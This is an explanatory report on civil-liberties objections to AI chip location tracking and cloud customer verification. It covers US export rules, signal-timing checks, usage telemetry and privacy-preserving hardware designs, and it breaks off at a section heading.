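# Civil-liberties objections to AI chip tracking and cloud customer verification

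## How AI chips are tracked and cloud customers are identified

Governments can use AI chip tracking and cloud customer verification to find out who controls large amounts of computing power. Chip tracking checks where the hardware is, for example whether a processor shipped to a firm in Malaysia is still in Malaysia. Customer verification, also known as know-your-customer or KYC, requires companies that rent out such hardware over the internet to establish who their customers are. Most of the rules are American and grew out of export control, the law governing which goods may leave the country and who may receive them. Their main purpose is to keep Chinese companies from building advanced AI on American chips.

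Privacy advocates, open-source developers and libertarians object to AI chip tracking and cloud customer checks, and their worry is only partly about China. They expect that a system for monitoring some chips and some customers will become a permanent way to monitor computing in general, and that people will eventually need a licence to compute. Judging that prediction requires some knowledge of what the chips are, what a check involves and what the law now requires.

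### Chips, data centres and rented compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for video games. The chips discussed here are data-centre models powerful enough to fall under US export controls, and ordinary laptops don't contain them.

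A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power supply and cooling they need. A large one for AI may hold tens of thousands of these chips wired together. Many owners rent the chips out by the hour to customers, who can log in and run programs from anywhere. A company that rents out computing power this way is a cloud provider (US rules call the service infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), and the customer's program and data are the workload. Amazon and Microsoft are well-known providers. A newer group of firms, the neoclouds, mainly rent out GPUs.

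Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chip-hours or total operations. Governments have taken an interest in it because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and research ideas spread through papers and people who change jobs. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with serial numbers that have to be shipped across borders. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces nearly all of the most advanced ones. The most ambitious projects also need so many chips that their electricity use is hard to hide from power companies and governments. One Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

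Compute is hard to track once the chips have left the factory. A server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits in the back of a van. Renting creates a different difficulty, because a company in Shenzhen can use a chip remotely around the clock while the chip stays at the location listed in its export papers. No location check would reveal that. For this reason, officials who began by asking where the chips were have also asked who was using them.

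### What a check consists of

Location verification means any check that a chip is in the country where it is allowed to be. The oldest method is inspection, in which someone visits the data centre and reads the serial numbers. Inspection is reliable for the day of the visit but takes a lot of labour. A sworn statement from the company that holds the chips takes far less, but is only as reliable as the company is honest. Signal timing is the newest method and the one that worries critics most. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip cannot be far away.

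Customer verification takes its name and much of its method from banking. A cloud provider records the customer's name and address, finds out who owns the company, checks the payment details and sometimes asks what the computing is for. Chip sellers already do something similar. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes "red flags" that should prompt a seller to ask questions. They include a company with almost no online presence, a company whose English website differs suspiciously from its website in another language, and an order with no known installation address. A residential address counts as a red flag only if the order contains more chips than personal use would explain, so a hobbyist with one card at home does not trigger it.

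The law firm Miller & Chevalier lists the checks that BIS recommends alongside these flags. Sellers should find out when the customer was incorporated, get a certificate from the end user detailing the intended use, and ask the data centre for a sworn statement, which they should verify independently if they can. They should also consider whether the data centre can run the equipment.

These are recommendations, but a firm that ignores them takes some risk. Many export offences depend on what the exporter knew, and the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. Officials may also infer knowledge from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a seller that sees a red flag and asks nothing is not protected. This definition helps explain how companies behave under the newest rule, because a firm that fears such an inference has a strong reason to collect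 more information about its customers than the rule requires.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

For a long time, US export law had little to do with renting computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that position in 2014. An export meant shipping an item abroad or letting someone abroad download code. US export controls therefore did not stop a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip from renting the same chip in a third country.

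That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, meaning that the agency puts it into force first and takes public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS administers the rule but did not draft it. According to the agency's own press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage, hence the title.)

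Under the rule, anyone who exports AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS decides each application case by case. The text covers data centres "wherever located", but a sale between two American firms for use in the United States is ordinarily not an export, so the rule mainly affects data centres abroad.

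The test is where a company has its headquarters, regardless of the user's nationality or location. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is therefore covered. A Chinese doctoral student who rents eight chips on her own account is not, because she has no headquarters and her rental is far below the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, gives that threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

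1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

So "significant" means access to roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s, a later and faster Nvidia model. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, running 760 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million. University groups and hobbyists do not spend that much, but a well-funded start-up might. A cluster of this size is small by the standards of the largest AI companies. A provider cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's access over several buildings, because the total includes all "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single whole.

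BIS requires data centre operators to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. It places the same duty on chip exporters and on foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In practice, a data centre operator has to learn a customer's legal name, its headquarters, its ultimate parent, the chain of companies in between, and how much compute it is using. The operator has to ask every customer about ownership, because it needs the answers to identify which ones are Chinese companies. A German carmaker that rents 2,000 chips can expect the same ownership questions as a shell company in Labuan.

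The rule is less clear about which customers a provider must question. Its preamble refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a provider doesn't need to question small customers. If it applies to the combined use of all Chinese-owned customers, ten modest accounts could together reach it, and the provider would need to know who owns each of them. This may be the rule's most important ambiguity for privacy. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and on how use is added up.

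The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for an innocent purpose and later begins to provide significant compute to a covered company, its owner or operator must get a licence then. A customer can become a covered company when a Chinese group buys it, so checking customers only when they open an account will not be enough. Data centres that were already serving such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

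BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement. Online shops and social media companies use these programs to choose what to show their users, and BIS reasons, plausibly, that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption makes the purpose of a workload legally relevant, so a provider that wants to rely on it has to know what the customer is doing with the chips. Ownership records don't show this. A written assurance from the customer might be enough, though inspecting the workload itself would be more reliable and far more intrusive.

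The rest of the rule deals more with destinations than with customers. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists requires chips to report their location.

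Two older duties still apply alongside the new one. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to sell the chips themselves to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the terms for selling certain chips to China itself, limits total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers. It also requires the Chinese buyer, which is subject to Chinese law, to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely.

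All of this falls well short of a general requirement for cloud providers to identify their customers. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a requirement much closer to that for foreign customers of American providers, and privacy objections have centred on it.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require businesses to keep track of their AI chips abroad to combat smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version of it with considerable support from both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted.

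Sponsors of such bills often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, because Congress passes it every year. Unnamed sources in the same news item expected the Chip Security Act to be in the "manager's amendment" to the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for floor debate. Inclusion indicates that senior senators support a measure but does not enact it. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against beginning debate on the defence bill, over the Iran war and the bill's cost.

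By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version was still the Armed Services Committee's text, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Floor amendments could still add to the committee's text, and the two chambers have to agree on a single version before the president can sign it. The Chip Security Act had good prospects at that point but no legal force. The tech industry opposes it and two other chip bills that were in the same package.

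### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool dating from 2025 that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face lawmakers over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and it is applying the new remote access rule worldwide.

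Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free, and the company says it requires the tool to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from communication delays and from telemetry, the technical readings a server sends out about itself (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). In Southeast Asia, Nvidia has also reportedly made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

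There is little public information about what BIS gets from this tracking. Stanciuc reports that records from Fleet Intelligence feed BIS audits. That could mean that a cloud provider hands over a file when an auditor asks about a particular shipment, or that Nvidia routinely passes on location records for whole fleets. The difference matters for privacy, because an auditor's request leaves a record of what was asked and why, whereas a regular supply of records allows officials to search without first having a reason.

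Nvidia, a private company, set the tracking requirement as a term for its customers, without a public vote or an agency comment process. A neocloud that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, but it has few alternatives because Nvidia designs most of the chips. As a result, by the end of 2026 many cloud providers outside the United States faced a tracking duty that Congress was still debating.

### Who objects, and from what interest

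Civil-liberties critics raise three separate objections, and a person could hold any one of them without sharing the others. Privacy groups focus on the records, because a cloud provider that must identify its customers builds up files on them, and governments have ways to obtain those files. Open-source developers, who publish their code or models for anyone to use, often work without a company behind them and sometimes without giving their real names. They fear identity checks and compliance costs that a large firm would barely notice. Libertarians go further and reject the idea that anyone should need permission to run a calculation.

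Companies and governments with other interests also use some of the civil-liberties arguments. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, criticized the AI Diffusion Rule on grounds that libertarians could share. BIS had promised that the rule would address only the most serious risks. SIA (2025) called that "simply incorrect" and described a worldwide licensing regime that covered mainstream computing products, including consumer products, "regardless of use case or cluster size". The criticism had merit, and the remote access control of November 2026 differs from the old rule on both points, since it has a minimum cluster size and exempts one use. But SIA's members sell chips, and its complaint was about lost sales and American market leadership. Cloud companies have a similar stake, since every question they must ask a customer gives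 that customer a reason to try a foreign rival.

The Chinese government has also objected to chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had these functions. The government probably wasn't acting out of concern for anonymous computing, since it requires its citizens to register for internet services under their real names.

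A chipmaker can be right that a rule is too broad even when the argument serves its own interests, but its motive affects how long it will keep opposing the rule. Nvidia had resisted tighter controls for years, but by 30 November 2026, the day before a hearing in Congress, it was backing legislation to write the remote access rule into law. Privacy groups and open-source developers who had counted on the industry's lobbyists lost their most powerful ally that week, though their own case had not changed.

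## What each check reveals about users, and how little it needs to reveal

Whether a check counts as surveillance depends on what it collects. A timed signal to a processor in Malaysia reveals much less about anyone than a cloud provider's customer file containing a passport number, card details and a log of every session. The provider may hold that file whether or not a government asks for it.

### When a check becomes surveillance

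For this subject, a workable definition of surveillance is data collection that identifies a person, runs continuously, covers people whom nobody suspects, and produces results that someone can search later for other purposes. Each of these is a matter of degree. A check is surveillance if it scores high on all four and is not if it scores low on all four, regardless of whether it was meant only to stop smuggling or how much people dislike it.

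Registration, inspection and ordinary business records each have some of these features. A chip register names owners whether or not they have done anything wrong, but it records only one fact that rarely changes and nothing about what the owner does. An inspector in a data centre may see far more than any register holds, but only on the day of the visit and usually at a site chosen for a reason. A cloud provider's billing records name every customer and are kept continuously. They remain ordinary business records as long as the provider uses them only to run its business. If a government orders the provider to keep them for years, or gets a standing right to search them, they become surveillance even if the provider records nothing new.

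*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, and distinguished two of the roles a provider could play. In record keeping, the provider collects and stores information about customers. In verification, it actively checks something, such as a customer's identity or the size of a training run. Although record keeping is the more passive role, it can reveal much more about customers than an active check that returns a yes or no and stores nothing. One use the paper lists for record keeping is finding out who was responsible after an incident, which can mean searching old records about people who were under no suspicion when the provider made them.

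Ratings of how intrusive a check is can leave out the data that stays in a database afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rated ten checks by the access they require. It rated on-site inspection "invasive", and both signal timing and customer verification "not invasive". Those ratings seem right for the moment of the check, but if they counted stored data, customer verification would probably rank as more invasive than a one-day visit.

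Most customers large enough to interest export officials are companies, and a company's trade secrets differ from a person's privacy. The distinction is less clear for a two-person start-up or a researcher who rents chips in her own name.

### Four levels of information

Checks can collect four levels of information, ordered here roughly from least to most revealing: where the hardware is, who the customer is, how much computing the customer uses and in what pattern, and what the workload contains. For some users the order differs. For example, a developer who publishes her code under a pseudonym may care more about protecting her name than her code.

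To find out what providers already collect, Heim and colleagues used interviews with commercial providers and the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the neocloud CoreWeave. They did not list the location of the hardware, which a provider knows because it runs the machines. New laws could add to every level except perhaps the last. For example, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chip Security Act as Senator Cotton introduced it could make chips check in periodically with a server and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

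| Level | What cloud providers already collect | What a rule adds or would add |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hardware is | The site of each server | Chip Security Act (bill): regular location checks and reports of suspected diversion |
| Who the customer is | Names, addresses, phone numbers, card and bank details, tax numbers, identity documents, IP addresses, devices, login times and places | November 2026 rule: headquarters, ultimate parent and the owners in between. 2024 proposal: verified identity of every foreign customer and its real owners |
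| How much is used, and in what pattern | Chips ordered, hours used, power draw, traffic between servers; at some providers, how busy each chip is | November 2026 rule: the total compute supplied to Chinese-owned companies across linked sites. 2024 proposal: a report when a foreign customer trains a very large model |
| What the workload contains | Normally nothing, because providers design their services so that they do not keep or inspect code and data | November 2026 rule: no duty to look, though the exemption for recommender systems gives providers a reason to ask |

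Providers thus already hold much of the information the rules require, and they share some of it with fraud-prevention services, marketing contractors and governments that present an enforceable request. Supporters of the rules can fairly say that customers lack privacy even without them. But a legal duty to collect the information still reduces customers' choice, because it applies to every provider in the country. Without that duty, a provider may decide to collect less, and customers who object can look for one that does.

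The levels also differ in how easily a customer can lie. Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of the identity data but can hardly alter the billing data, since the provider's own systems count the chips and hours. A government that keeps finding false names will therefore be tempted to rely more on usage data, which is harder to fake but also reveals more about the customer's work.

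### What a timed signal shows

Location verification by signal timing only requires a chip to reply and prove which chip it is. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse a recorded reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this a challenge-response protocol.

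Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which comes to 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number. The signal went out and came back, so it had about 5 milliseconds for each leg:

10 ms ÷ 2 = 5 ms one way

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server, and it may be much closer, because routers, congestion and the chip's own processing all add delay, and cables rarely run straight. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels about 11,050 km by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the straight-line distance is 7,500 km.

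A circle with a radius of 1,000 km has an area of about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly that of India. That is too large to identify a building, but it can be enough to tell an export official what they most want to know, which is whether a chip is in China. If the landmark server is in Singapore, the circle includes all of peninsular Malaysia, while the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. Any reply faster than about 19 milliseconds shows that the chip is in neither Hainan nor mainland China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials can use the method to rule out that a chip is further away than it should be.

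It is much harder to show that the chip is in Malaysia and has not moved to Singapore. The two countries' main cities are only about 300 km apart, and IAPS mentions an even closer pair, Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart. IAPS treats showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country as a separate problem from finding a chip that could be anywhere. The first is easier and reveals less, so for now it suits both privacy and enforcement. That may soon change, because the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia give officials some reason to want a more precise location too.

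A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply proves nothing about its location. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out, whoever runs the machine can add delay but cannot remove it. An honest owner with a poor connection therefore looks the same as a smuggler. After some experiments with real signal times, IAPS estimated that a strict version of the test, which assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. The timing check itself discloses very little, but someone then has to investigate the failures with questions, a video tour or a visit, which can disclose a lot about people who did nothing wrong.

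Officials could allow slower replies, but each extra millisecond would let a cheat conceal about 100 km of fibre, according to *5G CATS* (2026). *5G CATS* proposes measuring the delay over a 5G mobile network instead, and in simulation its design caught every attempt to relay the signal over 300 km. The design also ties the chip to one mobile cell, which locates it far more precisely than a server several hundred kilometres away would.

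Precision also increases when several landmark servers time the same chip. Each timing places the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay tried this on rented GPUs. For one in Sofia, timings to 30 landmarks narrowed the location only to the scale of a continent. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not exclude Reykjavik. For another GPU, they used 168 probes around the world, and the estimated location was within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. The nearest probe got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself put the machine within 79 km of that probe. The estimate for a third GPU, which was further from any probe, was within 270 km of its declared site.

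Those probes belong to a public measurement network and only timed a connection to the server. A government therefore doesn't need a new law to find the rough location of a server on the open internet. A law would add the signed reply, which ties the location to one chip.

An area 44 km in radius may contain millions of people but only one or two data centres with the right kind of hardware, so anyone with a list of data centres could often identify the building. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says that timing would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing, "not even where exactly the chip is". He is right about the customer's activity, but how much timing reveals about the chip's location depends on how many landmark servers take part and what else the verifier knows. IAPS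 puts the precision of timing methods between about 10 km and 1,000 km, and concedes in a footnote that finer results may raise privacy problems.

One check places a chip in a region at one moment, while hourly checks build a history of when its owner switched it off, lost the connection or moved it. IAPS would treat a lasting change in a chip's usual reply time as a hint that someone has moved it, although a new cable route can have the same effect. Chips in racks mostly stay in place for years, so the log would usually show little of interest. It would still run continuously and cover people under no suspicion, and it would identify them once someone linked it to a register of owners.

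Proposals for tracking tend to include such a register. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timing checks backed by physical inspections. It recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales, and that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. The central list makes it harder for a smuggler to hide behind a chain of resellers, but it is also the part of the system that someone could search later. How long that body keeps the timing logs and who else may see them probably matter more for privacy than how accurate the timing is.

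Software can also recognise a chip without a key. Alpay and Alpay measured how long different parts of a GPU took to reach its memory, and the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. They could use it to tell two GPUs apart every time, though the two were different products, which made the test easier. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. They suggest using such fingerprints in place of stored keys, which someone with physical access might extract. Such a fingerprint identifies a chip as a serial number would, but the owner can't remove it.

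### What usage patterns give away

A provider can learn a good deal about a workload without opening it. The simplest inference needs only the invoice. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Each can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40% of that speed:

1,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations

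Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It gives a rough upper limit on the size of any model the customer trained that month. That limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

Telemetry also reveals what kind of work a customer is doing. Large training runs keep the chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks, with heavy, regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the outside. Answering users' questions produces a load that rises and falls. If a load is steady for six weeks and then starts to fluctuate, the provider can guess that its customer has finished a model and put it into service. The provider may be able to guess this before any announcement, and competitors and investors would pay for that information.

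Researchers have automated this sort of guess. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on readings from more than 3,000 workloads in an MIT dataset reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Other classifiers used power draw alone. Even at 95% accuracy, most of the workloads flagged could be innocent. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, ten of them are of the kind a regulator is looking for, and the classifier is wrong one time in twenty. It will flag nine or ten of the right workloads along with about 500 innocent ones. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. They add that classification would probably be harder in a real data centre, because researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance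 of AI Compute* that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

The natural response to false alarms and disguises is to collect more detailed readings, which come closer to revealing the content. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some readings taken inside a server could expose details of a customer's data.

A rule based only on quantity can avoid most of this. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without inspecting code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The detailed readings would then stay with the provider, which already has them, and customers who never come near the threshold would not appear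 in a government file.

### Designs that disclose less

Some designs would let a company prove a fact to a verifier without revealing the underlying details. The simplest is a signed chip identity, a form of attestation. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, the chip signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, along with a start-up process that accepts only approved firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The verifier learns that a specific, genuine chip signed the message and that its firmware is approved, but learns nothing about the workload. The user has to trust the manufacturer to vouch for the keys, though each secret key should exist only inside its chip. Nvidia already offers customers proof of identity and location through Fleet Intelligence.

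The chip's identity is permanent, which reduces privacy because anyone who collects its signed replies can link them all to the same chip. A device can prove cryptographically that it belongs to a genuine batch without showing which member it is. But this would hide the chip's identity, which an official looking for one missing chip needs to know.

Confidential computing protects the workload from the company that runs the machine. The processor sets aside a sealed area, or trusted execution environment, whose contents the operating system and the provider's staff cannot read. Customers control who receives the keys to their data, and the chip's signing key lets them confirm that the sealed area is real before they send anything. Cloud providers already sell this service. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could also run a required safety test inside the sealed area and send the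 regulator the signed result, while keeping the code and the model secret. This use is still at the research stage.

Users of confidential computing have to trust the chip's designer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's version, SGX. Even so, confidential computing could give customers more privacy than they have now. A provider that cannot read its customers' data cannot hand the data to a government either. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage, because foreign customers might otherwise refuse to use providers under another country's oversight.

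A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. A company could in principle prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the model, the data or the exact figure. It would hand over no key, and the verifier would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it. For the largest AI models, zero-knowledge proofs are only a proposal, because producing one takes far more computing than the work it describes. Ansari cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who judged the method too inefficient for large training runs and suggested that the two sides agree on a neutral computing cluster for their checks.

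*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware called FlexHEG. A second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure around both would wipe the secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for the work done. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, their guarantee processors would combine the receipts into a total, X + Y + Z, and then show the verifier only a statement that the total is below some limit.

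The user would have to trust whoever designs and builds these parts. Petrie and colleagues want the designs open for anyone to examine, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that it may be important for separate parties to make the processor and the enclosure. The signing key would stay in the device, but the power to change the device's rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of governments. For civil liberties, this choice probably matters more than the encryption. The device could be limited to helping its owner prove things, but if it also enforces rules, it can refuse to run a program. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they install an update about every three months. They concede that a worldwide system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse, though they think the potential would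 be smaller if several major states had to approve every rule. FlexHEG remains a proposal, and its designers expect that strong physical security could take several years to achieve.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that strong flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could rely on the chips to follow the rules wherever they were. A privacy advocate might accept that exchange, but a libertarian who minds the rules more than the tracking would probably think it a bad one.

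### Whether privacy and verification conflict

Researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG was meant to combine perfect privacy with perfect verification. Chips would enforce an agreed set of rules themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also forbid any later update that made the chips report back. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions.

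Some rules concern things that a chip cannot detect. A program that searches software for security holes performs the same operations whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them, so officials who care about the user's intent need information from elsewhere. New hardware also can't reasonably be trusted to be flawless, so early devices would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors need a register of owners and locations, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The ban on intrusive updates would also require a definition of "reporting back" precise enough for a machine to apply, and governments would have to agree to limit their own powers.

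Despite these serious obstacles, verification can in principle preserve privacy. If the question is precise and both sides agree on which computation it concerns, a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier the answer and nothing more. Privacy and verification conflict when the verifier also wants to be sure that no computation has been left out. To prove that it has never trained a model above a certain size, a company has to show that its declared workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. The verifier can check this only if it knows how many chips the company has, and cryptography does not remove the need for someone to count them.

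Even if each answer reveals only yes or no, a verifier can learn much more by asking repeatedly. A verifier that may ask only whether a customer used more than 10²⁵ operations learns one fact. But if it may choose a new threshold each time, it can halve the remaining range with every question, leaving about a thousandth of the original range after ten. Timing checks have the same weakness, since each additional landmark server provides more information about where the chip is. The privacy of these designs therefore depends partly on limiting the number of questions, and the law would have to set that limit.

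Enforcing US export controls as they stood in late 2026 conflicts only mildly with users' privacy. A coarse timing check, an ownership record and a count of chips are usually enough to determine whether the rules apply. Nobody has to inspect a workload, except perhaps when a provider relies on the exemption for recommender systems. A government that wanted to catch dangerous uses of AI would get little help from these checks and would need information about the workloads themselves.

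## Privacy objections to identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the most far-reaching American plan for identifying cloud customers. It would have required American cloud providers to find out which customers were foreign and verify their identities. The plan was only partly about AI and was mainly meant to help investigators trace hackers who rent American servers. Because the requirement had no minimum size, it would have applied to a foreigner renting one cheap server for a weekend. It therefore drew privacy objections that a rule aimed at clusters of 760 chips largely avoids.

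### What the 2024 proposal required

The proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. President Obama declared one over malicious hacking in April 2015, and President Trump relied on it when he signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, as Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) explain in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*. Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign cloud customers. The order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which operators linked to Russia got into US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. The effort then stalled because the industry pushed back, according to Allison and Triolo (2024) in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*.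 President Biden revived it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which also directed the department to make providers report foreigners who trained large AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) turned the two orders into draft regulations. They covered any service that offers processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets customers run software they choose. This included free trials and virtual private servers (portions of a physical machine that customers can use as their own computers). In its commentary, BIS added content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay traffic to hide users' IP addresses from the sites they visit.

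Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain the customer's full legal name, street address, email address, phone number, means of payment (including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet) and the locations from which they would use the service. It would then have logged the IP address, date and time of each login. For a company, the provider would also have had to identify everyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control". BIS left out national identity numbers, which it judged unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

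The provider then had to check this information, with documents or in some other way, until it reasonably believed it knew the customer's true identity. It had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

Most of the file would have stayed with the provider. Once a year, the provider would have told the department how it checked customers, how many it had, and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. It would have had to report a customer's name only if it knew that a foreigner might use its service to train a large AI model capable of helping with hacking or similar abuse. That report would have included the customer's address, payment details and IP addresses. Allison and Triolo also list the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's own cybersecurity practices.

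The Secretary of Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a particular foreigner, or from a whole country with a record of hacking through American servers. Providers that broke the rules risked large fines and, if they did so knowingly, criminal penalties.

### Why Americans would have been checked too

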